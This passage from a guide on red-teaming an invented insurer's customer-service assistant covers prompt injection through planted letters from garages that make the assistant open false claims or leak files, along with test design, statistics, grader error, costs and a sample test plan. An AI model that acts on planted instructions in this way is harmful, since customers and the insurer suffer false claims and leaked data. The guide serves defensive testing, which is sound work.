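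The three failures that the tests on the local model missed are more worrying. Perhaps two involved letters in Spanish, and the local model passed only because its Spanish was too poor to follow the planted instruction. To catch this, the testers should include ordinary tasks and check that the local model can open a claim when a customer makes a legitimate request for one in Spanish.

The testers have to choose scenarios independently of the local model's failures. If they had attacked the local model first and kept only the attacks that worked, the row for local passes would be empty. They would have missed the three commercial failures that the local model did not share, and the local model would have appeared to reveal every failure of the commercial one.

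The insurer should set a passing standard for the stand-in before it sees the table. It might require the stand-in to reveal at least 90% of the hosted model's failures, including every leak of another customer's file. This stand-in reveals 75%, so the testers can use it to develop attacks and investigate causes, but they still have to run all 60 scenarios on the hosted model whenever they need a result for the launch.

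## How many trials are needed, and what do they cost on each target?

Running 60 scenarios 20 times on each of two models takes 2,400 trials. That may be far too many or too few, depending on what the head of claims wants to know.

She would postpone the launch over a single leak of a customer's file, so one leak is enough to decide, provided someone has checked that it is real and doesn't happen without the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". But she might accept a few false claims a month, and she can't tell from one successful letter how many to expect. To estimate that, she needs a rate from repeated trials.

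### How precise is a measured rate?

An attack success rate estimates the attack's true probability of success. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true probability in about 95% of repeated tests.

Suppose 12 of 200 trials with hostile letters end in a false claim, so the measured rate p is 6%. Wilson's method gives the interval

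(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 3.5% to 10.2%. If the insurer expects 1,000 such letters a year, it should plan for anything from 35 to 102 false claims.

When no trial fails, the results still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

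Comparing two targets takes more trials than many people expect. The usual approximation for the number per target is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True rates on the two targets | Independent trials per target |
|---|---|
| 12% and 3% | About 130 |
| 6% and 3% | About 750 |
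| 6% and 5% | About 8,200 |

The insurer should therefore decide how large a difference in rates would change its choice of model before deciding how many trials to run. If it would choose the cheaper model whenever the rates are within three percentage points of each other, it has no reason to pay for the trials in the last row.

### Why repeats are worth less than new scenarios

These figures assume independent trials. Twenty runs of one letter aren't independent evidence about hostile letters in general, because a letter that has worked once is more likely to work again.

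The correlation between repeats, r, measures how strong this effect is. At r = 0, every letter has the same chance of success and a repeat is as informative as a new letter. At r = 1, each letter either always works or never does, and every repeat after the first is wasted. With m repeats per scenario, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the total number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information. Here are four ways to spend 1,000 trials when r = 0.3:

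| Scenarios | Repeats of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Repeating scenarios can't make up for having too few of them. At this correlation, 50 scenarios provide no more information than about 167 independent trials, however many times the testers run them.

To tell 6% from 3% with five repeats per scenario, the insurer would need 1,650 trials per target (750 × 2.2), spread over 330 scenarios, and that many letters would be hard to write in ten working days. Running 60 scenarios 20 times each is equivalent to about 179 independent trials, enough to tell 12% from 3% but not 6% from 3%. Using the same scenarios on both targets helps somewhat, because a letter that is weak against one model is often weak against the other, and a paired analysis removes that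 shared variation.

The correction matters most when no trial succeeds. For the 1,000 trials in the first row, it would raise the upper bound from 0.3% to about 2%. The 2% figure relies on a guess at r, because a tester can't estimate r without any successes. A cautious tester would assume that r is 1 and count only the 50 scenarios, which raises the bound to about 6%.

Whether repeats count as separate trials depends on what the testers want to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance it released in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the invented insurer example, one letter worked in 12 of 100 trials. This is a good estimate for that letter, with an interval of about 7% to 20%, but it can't be extended to other garages' letters. The design effect applies to estimates for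 the wider population, which also assume that the testers' scenarios resemble what attackers would send.

NIST's data show how much r can differ between tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, results varied less between repeats of the same question but more between questions. An evaluator would therefore learn more from adding questions to the table set, while repeats would be more useful for the fallacy set.

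The insurer should therefore estimate r from a pilot of perhaps 20 scenarios run ten times each. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) calculates the number of repeats from such a pilot as four times the variance within scenarios divided by the variance between them. At r = 0.3 that is about nine repeats, enough for 80% of the variation in the scenarios' measured rates to reflect real differences between them. Repeating each scenario that often helps the testers decide which letters to fix first, but it isn't the cheapest way to estimate an overall rate.

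Żatuchin studied which brands chatbots recommend, not attacks, and his company sells a product that uses the protocol. His first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but he withdrew those recommendations after discovering that the results behind them came from synthetic data. In the corrected analysis, one or two runs were enough across 250 different questions, but there wasn't enough data on five versions of a single question to determine how many runs were needed. This is a good reason to run a pilot instead of copying another study's sample size.

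### How hard did the attacker try?

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each letter from a garage has an independent 1% chance of working, a garage that sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one false claim. An upper bound of 1% is therefore less reassuring if letters are cheap and nobody notices the failed ones.

Researchers often confuse the success rate of a single attempt with that of the best of many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the grader, while the older method generated only one. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. They also gave a small Llama 2 model harmful requests without a jailbreak,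 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one answer graded as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different grader.

A definition of success can also require an attack to work repeatedly rather than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that this can sharply lower a reported rate, because it removes prompts that worked once by luck. Testers can easily mistake a lucky success for a strong attack. Suppose they try 100 letters once each, and every letter has a 5% chance of working. About five will succeed and look like excellent attacks, but each will fail 95% of the time on a retest. The testers should use new trials to measure any letter they selected for its success.

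Real attackers also learn from what fails, so the rate for a fixed set of letters reflects only the effort put into writing them. The report should state how many hours the testers spent, what they could see, how many versions they tried, and whether the rate is per attempt or per attacker. It could also give the share of objectives the testers had achieved after one, ten and 50 attempts. If that share is still rising at 50, the insurer has not found the maximum.

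### What if the grader makes mistakes?

The testers can count false claims by looking in the claims database. For other objectives, such as never promising excluded cover, someone has to judge each answer, and testers often give this job to another AI model. If a is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

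sa + f(1 − a).

Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures (s) and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable answers (f). An assistant that never fails will appear to fail 4% of the time. A true failure rate of 3% will be measured as about 6.6%, and 6% as about 9.2%. Testers can calculate the true rate, a, as (measured rate − f)/(s − f), but only if they know s and f for that target.

The grader's overall accuracy isn't enough to compare two systems' failure rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second. An insurer comparing a local model with a hosted one could easily have this problem, because the two models may phrase their answers differently.

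*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic graders with human judgements on two sets of answers. The best grader, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, matched the human judgements 92% and 95% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. Another grader was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Both sets were in English, and each came from researchers who had also designed one of the six graders.

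*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. In that study, people checked 6,642 answers that one automatic grader had marked as harmful, and agreed in only 1,437 cases by the paper's counts (its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). Four other graders did little better than chance on average at separating the real successes from the false ones.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. One attack in the second study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, even a rare grading error will occur many times, and the researchers examined only the answers that the first grader had flagged. Repeated trials have the same effect on a smaller scale at the insurer. If a grader wrongly flags 4% of acceptable answers, a letter that never works has a 34% chance of at least one reported success in ten trials. Because nobody labelled the unflagged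 answers, the second study can't show how many real failures a grader misses.

Small graders may miss many cases of compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters tended to label compliance as evasion when asked to sort answers into four classes without special training. The paper suggests counting how many answers the grader puts in each class. If the "complied" class is almost empty, testers should suspect the grader before concluding that the model resisted the attacks.

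The insurer's safest approach is to have claims handlers read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. If they find no failures in a sample of 300 unflagged answers, the failure rate among all unflagged answers is probably below 1%.

### The price of a hosted trial

Suppose a trial sends the model 8,000 tokens (the instructions, documents, customer's file and question) and gets 500 back. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at half those prices. Willison (2026) reports $2 and $10 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

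Open-weight models are cheaper to rent. Lushbinary, a vendor, listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 and $4.40 in June. LLM Gateway's *9 Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026 (Compared)*, also a vendor's page, listed gpt-oss-120b at $0.15 and $0.75 in July.

| Hosted model | One trial | 1,650 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.4 cents | $139 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2 cents | $69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 cents | $35 |
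| GLM-5.2 | 1.3 cents | $22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.16 cents | $2.60 |

A model that reasons at length before answering uses more output tokens, and a trial where the assistant uses a tool needs at least two requests. Even if these doubled or tripled the bill, it would still be small compared with the testers' fees.

Anthropic halves the price of requests that can wait for batch processing. eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* gives limits of 100,000 requests or 256 MB per batch and a wait of up to 24 hours. Batches work well for single answers from the bare model but poorly for the complete assistant, which has to wait for the result of one request before it can send the next. Prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, is more helpful for the assistant. If 6,000 of the 8,000 input tokens are the same every time, caching cuts the price of an Opus 5.5 trial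 from 4.2 cents to about 1.9 cents after the first trial.

Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time, and Anthropic's vary by account tier. An account with a hypothetical limit of 200,000 input tokens a minute could run 25 trials a minute and finish 1,650 in just over an hour. An automated attack that needs 100,000 trials would take almost three days at the same limit.

People's time usually costs more than the tokens. If two claims handlers each spend two minutes on every answer, 1,650 trials take 110 hours of their time. This changes the best balance between scenarios and repeats. If C is the cost of writing a scenario and c the cost of running and grading a trial, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the most economical number of repeats:

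m = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r].

Suppose a scenario costs $20 of a tester's time and r is 0.3. When software checks the claims database and a trial costs 4.2 cents, the formula gives 33 repeats per scenario. When handlers have to read the results, which adds $2 to each trial, the formula gives about five. The insurer should therefore repeat each false-claim scenario many times, but test promises of cover with more scenarios and fewer repeats of each.

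### The price of a local trial

A local model has no charge per token, but someone has to pay for the machine and set it up. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median advertised rents for November of $0.72 an hour for an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and $4.61 for an H200, a data-centre chip. H200 listings range from $2.09 to $13.78.

The cost per trial is the hourly rent divided by the number of trials the machine completes per hour. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on one RTX 5090. The model produced 319 to 424 tokens a second with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. At the lower speed, the card could complete about 2,300 of the insurer's trials an hour, for 0.03 cents each.

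Throughput figures for short prompts would be badly misleading here. On the same card, another small model produced 4,678 tokens a second with short prompts and 411 with 8,000-token ones, though the short-prompt test also ran more requests at once. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) reports 9,271 tokens a second for a Qwen model on an H100, a data-centre chip, but its prompts were only 512 tokens long.

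Large models need far more hardware. Yotta Labs (2026), another vendor, lists eight H200s for GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, or about $37 an hour at the median rent. It lists at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, or about $295 an hour if they rent for the same price as H200s. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives the nearest figure for GLM-5.2's speed, 400 tokens a second for the smaller GLM-4.5 on six older chips. At that speed, a GLM-5.2 trial would cost about 1.28 cents, though newer chips should be faster.

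### When does going local pay for itself?

Let F be the extra fixed cost of going local, h the cost of a hosted trial and l the cost of a local one. After n trials, the insurer has spent hn on the hosted model or F + ln on the local one. These are equal when

n = F/(h − l).

If l is as high as h, the local model never catches up.

Suppose an engineer costs $800 a day and needs one day to set up the small model and three days for the large one. The insurer rents the machines and switches them off when they aren't in use.

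| Local model | F | l | Break-even with a rented open-weight model | Break-even with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b on one RTX 5090 | $800 | 0.03 cents | About 630,000 trials (gpt-oss-120b) | About 19,000 trials |
| GLM-5.2 on eight H200s | $2,400 | 1.28 cents | About 4 million trials (GLM-5.2) | About 82,000 trials |

The first comparison for gpt-oss-20b is with the larger model in its family. A company would probably charge less to host gpt-oss-20b itself, which would raise the break-even point further. The figure of 4 million depends heavily on the assumed speed. The break-even point would fall to about 220,000 if GLM-5.2 ran at 2,000 tokens a second, and there would be none below about 380 tokens a second. In the comparison with Opus 5.5, it would fall only from 82,000 to 61,000 at 2,000 tokens a second.

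Buying the hardware makes sense only for long-term use. Knoop and Holtmann calculate that a $2,000 RTX 5090 would take 292 days to pay for itself against OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5 nano, at 30 million tokens a day. Their calculation includes the card and electricity but not labour. The insurer's 1,650 trials would use about 14 million tokens, less than half of that daily volume.

All of these calculations assume that the machine is busy. In Patil's measurements, a small Llama model on an H100 cost $0.31 per million output tokens at full load and $7.60 at one request a second. The cost per token can easily be higher in a penetration test, because the machine sits idle while testers read transcripts and think. If the insurer kept the eight H200s running for ten eight-hour days and ran only 1,650 trials, the rent alone would be about $2,950, or $1.79 a trial. The testers should queue their trials,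 run many at once and then switch the machines off.

The insurer therefore won't save money by using a local model for a test of a few thousand trials, but it could for an automated attack search. Making 10,000 attempts at each of ten objectives would take 100,000 trials, which would cost about $4,200 on Opus 5.5. The small local model could run them in about 44 hours for roughly $830, including the engineer's day of work. The testers could then spend $69 on 1,650 hosted trials to find out which of the attacks they found also work on the model that customers will use.

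## Which target suits which purpose, and what does the written plan look like?

Searching for attacks on a cheap local model and confirming them on the hosted one suits the insurer, but not every organisation. The right target depends on what somebody needs to find out:

1. If the question is about a product that people use or will soon use, test that product, with the model, filters, documents and tools it will have.
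2. If the question is why an attack works, how to fix a weakness, or how an open-weight model behaves, test a local model.
3. If permission, confidentiality or cost rules out the right test, use a stand-in and limit the conclusion to what was tested.
4. If the limited conclusion couldn't change anybody's decision, don't run the test.

Suppose Company A refuses to let the insurer attack its model. The insurer builds a copy of the assistant on GLM-5.2 instead, and planted letters cause it to open unwanted claims in 14 of 320 trials. This shows that the claims software will act on a hijacked model's request, which may be enough to persuade the head of claims to add a confirmation screen. The test doesn't establish the rate on Company A's model, so she couldn't use it to judge whether that model resists planted letters better than a competitor's.

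Some attacks may be unacceptable to run on any target. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) advises testers to describe high-risk scenarios in the report even if they decide not to run them for social or other reasons.

### Three cases

The hospital and the researcher in this table are invented, like the insurer.

| | Insurer with a hosted model | Hospital with its own model | Researcher comparing models |
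|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the assistant ready for all customers? | Can text in a referral letter make the model leave an allergy out of a patient's summary? | Which of six models obeys planted instructions most often? |
| What to test | A copy of the complete assistant, calling Company A's model | A copy of the complete system, with the same weights file, precision and serving software | The six models in one simulated office, with identical tasks and tools |
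| What to leave out | Company A's servers, real customers, ordinary errors | Real patients, the live records system, the model's original training | Any particular company's documents, permissions and filters |
| Allowed conclusion | These attackers succeeded this often against this configuration on these dates | The same, for this hospital's configuration | These models ranked in this order on these tasks, as served on these dates |
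| Conclusion to avoid | "Company A's model is secure" | "This model is safe for hospitals" | "The winner is the safest choice for an insurer" |

The hospital's product runs on its own machines, so the first two steps of the procedure lead to the same target. No provider's filters protect the model, so the test should include the hospital's own safeguards.

Its testers also need help from medical experts, because a security specialist may not know which omission from a summary could kill a patient. For healthcare systems, Japan AISI suggests involving doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law.

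The hospital may want to know whether a doctor would notice the missing allergy. OWASP recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or "approval fatigue" can defeat human review. To test this, the hospital would show real doctors altered summaries of invented patients, which starts to resemble research on people. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* notes that NIST had its research protections office review all three protocols in the ARIA pilot. The hospital should at least consult its ethics committee.

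The researcher has to decide what "model" means. If all six models have open weights, she can run them on one machine with the same settings and no filters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that providers can't change or withdraw open weights, so other researchers can repeat her comparison later. If two of the six are closed, she can test those two only as services, and their providers' filters may affect the ranking.

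A simulated environment lets her test for serious harm without hurting anyone. In the DeepSeek comparison that NIST describes, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials, all in simulation. She could also copy the wording of CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 is "potentially more robust" against hijacking than "other evaluated PRC open-weight models", which limits the claim to the models CAISI tested.

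### Rehearse locally, confirm on the hosted model

The insurer has two questions. The head of claims wants to know whether a garage can open false claims through the hosted assistant, and her developers will want to know how to prevent it. The insurer can therefore use both targets in turn:

1. The testers write two-thirds of their scenarios before they attack anything.
2. They rehearse on the local model, where they correct mistakes in their own tools, develop attacks and look for causes.
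3. They add the remaining third, which can include attacks from the rehearsal. They then preregister the whole set, which means fixing the scenarios, the number of runs and the scoring rules before seeing any results from it.
4. They run the set on the hosted model without altering it.
5. The developers try out fixes on the local copy. The testers then repeat the set on the hosted model and add new attacks.

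The rehearsal can prevent some errors in the hosted test. OWASP advises sending a planted document through the real ingestion process instead of pasting it into the prompt. If the insurer's scanner garbles the letter, the testers should find out during the rehearsal. Otherwise, they might conclude from the hosted test that the model had resisted the attack.

The main weakness of this design is that the testers may tune the test to the local model. After three days they know how it tends to respond, and their attacks and scoring rules may suit it better than the hosted model. Writing most of the scenarios beforehand limits this. The testers should also report results for the rehearsed letters separately from the others. If the rehearsed letters work in 9% of hosted trials and the others in 2%, the combined rate depends mostly on how many of each the testers included.

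Testers who rehearse on a local model can also misjudge which attacks are worth trying on the hosted service. Japan AISI notes that providers of the latest commercial services have often taken measures against known attacks, so testers may want to concentrate on the newest methods. An old attack might work well in rehearsal but fail on the hosted service, wasting trials there.

The testers still need some time to explore the hosted assistant freely, and should report what they find separately from the preregistered results.

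Fixes that work locally may fail on the hosted model. An extra warning in the system prompt might stop every letter on the local model but make no difference on Company A's. Only the hosted retest can show whether the fix works for customers.

### The insurer's plan

In this version of the plan, a limited group of customers already uses the assistant. The testers work on a separate copy and make one brief check on the live system in January. All the details are invented.

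| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | By 25 January 2027, the head of claims decides whether to open the assistant to all customers on 1 February, open it with the claims tool off, or postpone. She postpones if the assistant still leaks another customer's file or a separated partner's new address. She turns the claims tool off if any planted letter opens an unwanted claim in the retest. |
| Target | A copy of the assistant that calls Company A's model by its snapshot name, as in the attached target record. Rehearsals use the self-hosted version, which has a record of its own. |
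| Objectives | The assistant (1) never shows one customer's file to another, and its search never returns another customer's letter; (2) never gives one partner on a joint policy the other's new address; (3) opens a claim only when the logged-in customer asks; (4) puts the customer's own date of damage in the claim summary; (5) never promises cover that the policy excludes. |
| Attackers | A customer with an ordinary account; a separated partner on a joint policy; a garage that can send letters but has no login; a customer whose damage happened before the policy began; a customer who wants a written promise. |
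| Permissions | The insurer's chief operating officer and the test lead sign this plan. Company A has agreed in writing to the attacks through a named test account, and to one check through the live account. Testers may log in as invented customers, plant letters, read the search and tool logs, and switch off the insurer's own filter to find causes. |
| Exclusions | Company A's servers; real customers' files; attempts to overload any system; tricks played on staff; jailbreaks unrelated to the objectives. The live assistant is off limits except on 21 January. |
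| Schedule | 7–9 December: local rehearsal. 10–11 December: free exploration of the hosted copy. Evening of 11 December: preregistration. 14–16 December: preregistered trials. 17–18 December: checks on serious findings, then clean-up. 8 January: report. |
| Trial budget | 60 scenarios: 10 for objective 1 and 4 for objective 2, with 20 runs each; 32 for objective 3 and 4 for objective 4, with 10 runs each; 10 for objective 5, with 5 runs each. That makes 690 trials, plus 300 without an attack as a baseline. Spending limit: $500. |
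| Stop conditions | Stop if real personal data appears, a test claim reaches the live claims system, an attack leads outside the scope, somebody may be attacking the insurer for real, Company A objects, the control prompts raise an alarm, or spending reaches the limit. Any tester can stop the test. Only the head of IT security can restart it. |
| Contacts | Test lead; head of IT security; developer on call; privacy officer; lawyer; Company A's security contact. Telephone numbers attached. |
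| Evidence handling | Record every input and output, with the time, settings and tool calls. Keep the records encrypted and open only to five named people. Put working attack texts in a restricted annex. Delete test passwords on the last day. The privacy officer decides what happens to any real personal data. Keep successful attacks for later retests. |
| Disclosure | Tell the head of claims about a confirmed leak the same day. Report flaws in the model itself to Company A within five working days. After the fixes, the insurer publishes its methods and results without working attacks, and the testers check the summary for accuracy first. |
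| Retest | 18–20 January: all 60 scenarios, plus 32 new letters, with 10 runs each, from testers who haven't seen the fixes. 21 January: one planted letter on the live system, aimed at an invented customer. |

A single unwanted claim is enough to turn off the claims tool. The rule is this strict because even if none of the 32 new letters works, the upper bound on the success rate is still about 3.5% with the correlation assumed earlier. At that rate, if garages sent 1,000 such letters a year, they could cause about three false claims a month, already close to what the head of claims would accept.

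The new letters matter because a developer can fix an example without fixing the weakness. If the filter learns to block one letter's exact wording, the old scenario passes, but a paraphrase may still work. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* also warns against treating a resolved prompt as proof that a whole class of failure is gone.

According to the essay, an organisation without stop conditions lets whichever tester is working at the time decide how much risk it takes. The plan should also say whether testers may explore a severe finding after confirming it. On the copy, the insurer's testers may continue as long as they stay within the scope. On the live system, they must stop after the first unwanted claim.

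Testers can't always tell in advance where an attack will lead. cph-sec's *Scoping an Engagement*, a chapter of an online red-teaming handbook, advises them to pause and consult the client if a flaw reaches a system that the client has excluded. Japan AISI also warns that a real attack may happen during the test. The testers should tell the insurer's head of IT security which accounts and addresses they are using, so that the insurer can quickly distinguish a real attack from the test.

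The evidence has to be complete enough for someone who wasn't there to work out what happened. A screenshot of a bad answer may leave out the earlier conversation, the settings, or the failed attempts. Japan AISI recommends using a proxy, a program that sits between the testers and the assistant and records everything they exchange. It also suggests taking screenshots when an attack succeeds, and using the records to repeat the attack after the fix.

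After the test, testers should remove the planted letters from the document store, and also from the search index and any cache, where OWASP warns that a deleted source can survive. They should also close their temporary accounts and restore any safeguard they switched off.

### How does the plan compare with published guidance?

Some practitioners would find this plan far too short. devansh recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages in nine sections, and thinks anything shorter must be missing something. His version adds an architecture diagram, a list of tools, and test cases for every item in the OWASP Top 10 for language models. The insurer can attach these, but the head of claims is more likely to read a short plan.

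The schedule is also tight. *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, HackerOne's description of its commercial service, allows about a week for scoping, 15 or 30 days for testing, and about another week for the report. According to the description, some weaknesses need retraining instead of a quick fix. If the insurer can't solve such a problem with its own filters and permissions by January, it will have to launch without the claims tool or postpone.

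OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a newer and more detailed method, version 1.0 of its GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which has eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, announced in July that the manual was open for public comment. One phase examines whether an attack can persist beyond a single conversation. This phase is still relevant to the insurer, even though it clears the assistant's memory after each trial, because a planted letter stays in the document store and can affect the next customer. At least one scenario should therefore involve two customers in succession.

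According to NeuralTrust, the manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. This would be a useful addition to the insurer's plan. For example, if letters from garages can trigger false claims, the claims department needs an alert for claims that no customer asked for, even after a fix.

#### Production or a copy?

Sources disagree most sharply about whether to attack the live system (production) or a copy of it (often called a staging environment). AWS argues for a copy in *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*. A hijacked agent in production can send real emails or change the real database, and planted text can remain in its memory and affect real users. AWS recommends giving the copy its own memory, tools and passwords, and putting network barriers between it and the live system. Appsecco, a security firm,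 also considers a staging or sandbox environment usually the safest.

According to Cobalt's *Testing Environments*, the firm prohibits its testers from altering or deleting data in production and from using automated exploitation there. They also need approval before exploiting a confirmed weakness. These limits would rule out most of the insurer's trials, since a successful letter creates a claim. In staging, Cobalt's testers can examine how an attacker might abuse a business process.

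Testing a copy can give the wrong answer, though. Japan AISI tells testers that results may differ from those in production. The insurer's copy might have a newer filter, tidier documents or a poor imitation of the real claims tool.

The law requires some European financial firms to run tests on live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out rules for these "threat-led" penetration tests, which imitate the methods of known attackers. According to FMA's *DORA*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, the tests target a firm's critical live systems. The requirement applies only to insurers that meet several size thresholds, including more than €1.5 billion in gross written premiums, and the authorities can still exempt them.

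The attack phase of such a test lasts at least 12 weeks, and most of the firm's staff don't know about it, because knowing would make them unusually alert. The European Commission acknowledges that the test could crash systems or expose data. The firm's test leader can therefore suspend the test, and testers must have "kill switches" tied to the agreed scope and dates. Testers must also securely delete any passwords they obtain.

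These rules and AWS's advice conflict less than they seem to, because the tests have different purposes. A threat-led test examines the whole firm, including whether its defenders notice an attack. Testing a copy can't show whether the insurer's night shift would spot a run of false claims, since nobody is watching the copy. But repeating a trial hundreds of times on a live claims system would be reckless, and testers can measure success rates on a copy if it resembles the original closely enough.

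Breach Craft's *AI & LLM Penetration Testing*, a page from another testing firm, describes a compromise for customer-facing chatbots, in which the firm typically starts in staging and then validates the key findings in production. The insurer's check on 21 January follows this approach. One letter can't establish a rate, but it can show if the live scanner, search or permissions work differently from the copy. The letter should mention only the invented customer's policy, so that a search for a real customer is unlikely to return it. The insurer will also need a threat-led test if it is large enough for one.

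#### Smaller disagreements

Practitioners also disagree about how far to pursue a successful attack. Schellman encourages clients to let testers show the full impact of a finding within the agreed scope, because this helps people see what they need to fix. Scarfone and colleagues note that a client can have testers stop before an action that would cause damage. The insurer can follow Schellman's advice when testing a copy, and let a false claim go all the way to an invented handler's screen.

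Sources disagree on whether to allow overload attacks. Cobalt excludes them from every environment. Japan AISI would allow them on a self-hosted model that only the organisation itself uses, but not on a commercial service where they could affect other customers. The insurer excludes them because none of its five objectives depends on them. The hospital might reasonably include them, since doctors may need a summary in an emergency and the hospital can overload a copy of the system without affecting patients.

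Guidance on alerts differs too. Japan AISI suggests asking the security team to suppress alerts that the test would set off in large numbers, and restoring them afterwards. OWASP wants filters and detection to work as they do in production. The insurer can keep its filters and alerts running in the copy and send the alerts to a separate screen, so they don't hide a real one.

devansh says that testers must destroy all test data after the engagement, while Japan AISI wants them to store the records for a set period. The insurer will need the successful attacks to check the fixes in January, and again whenever the assistant changes. It should therefore delete the passwords and keep the attacks where a dishonest garage can't find them.
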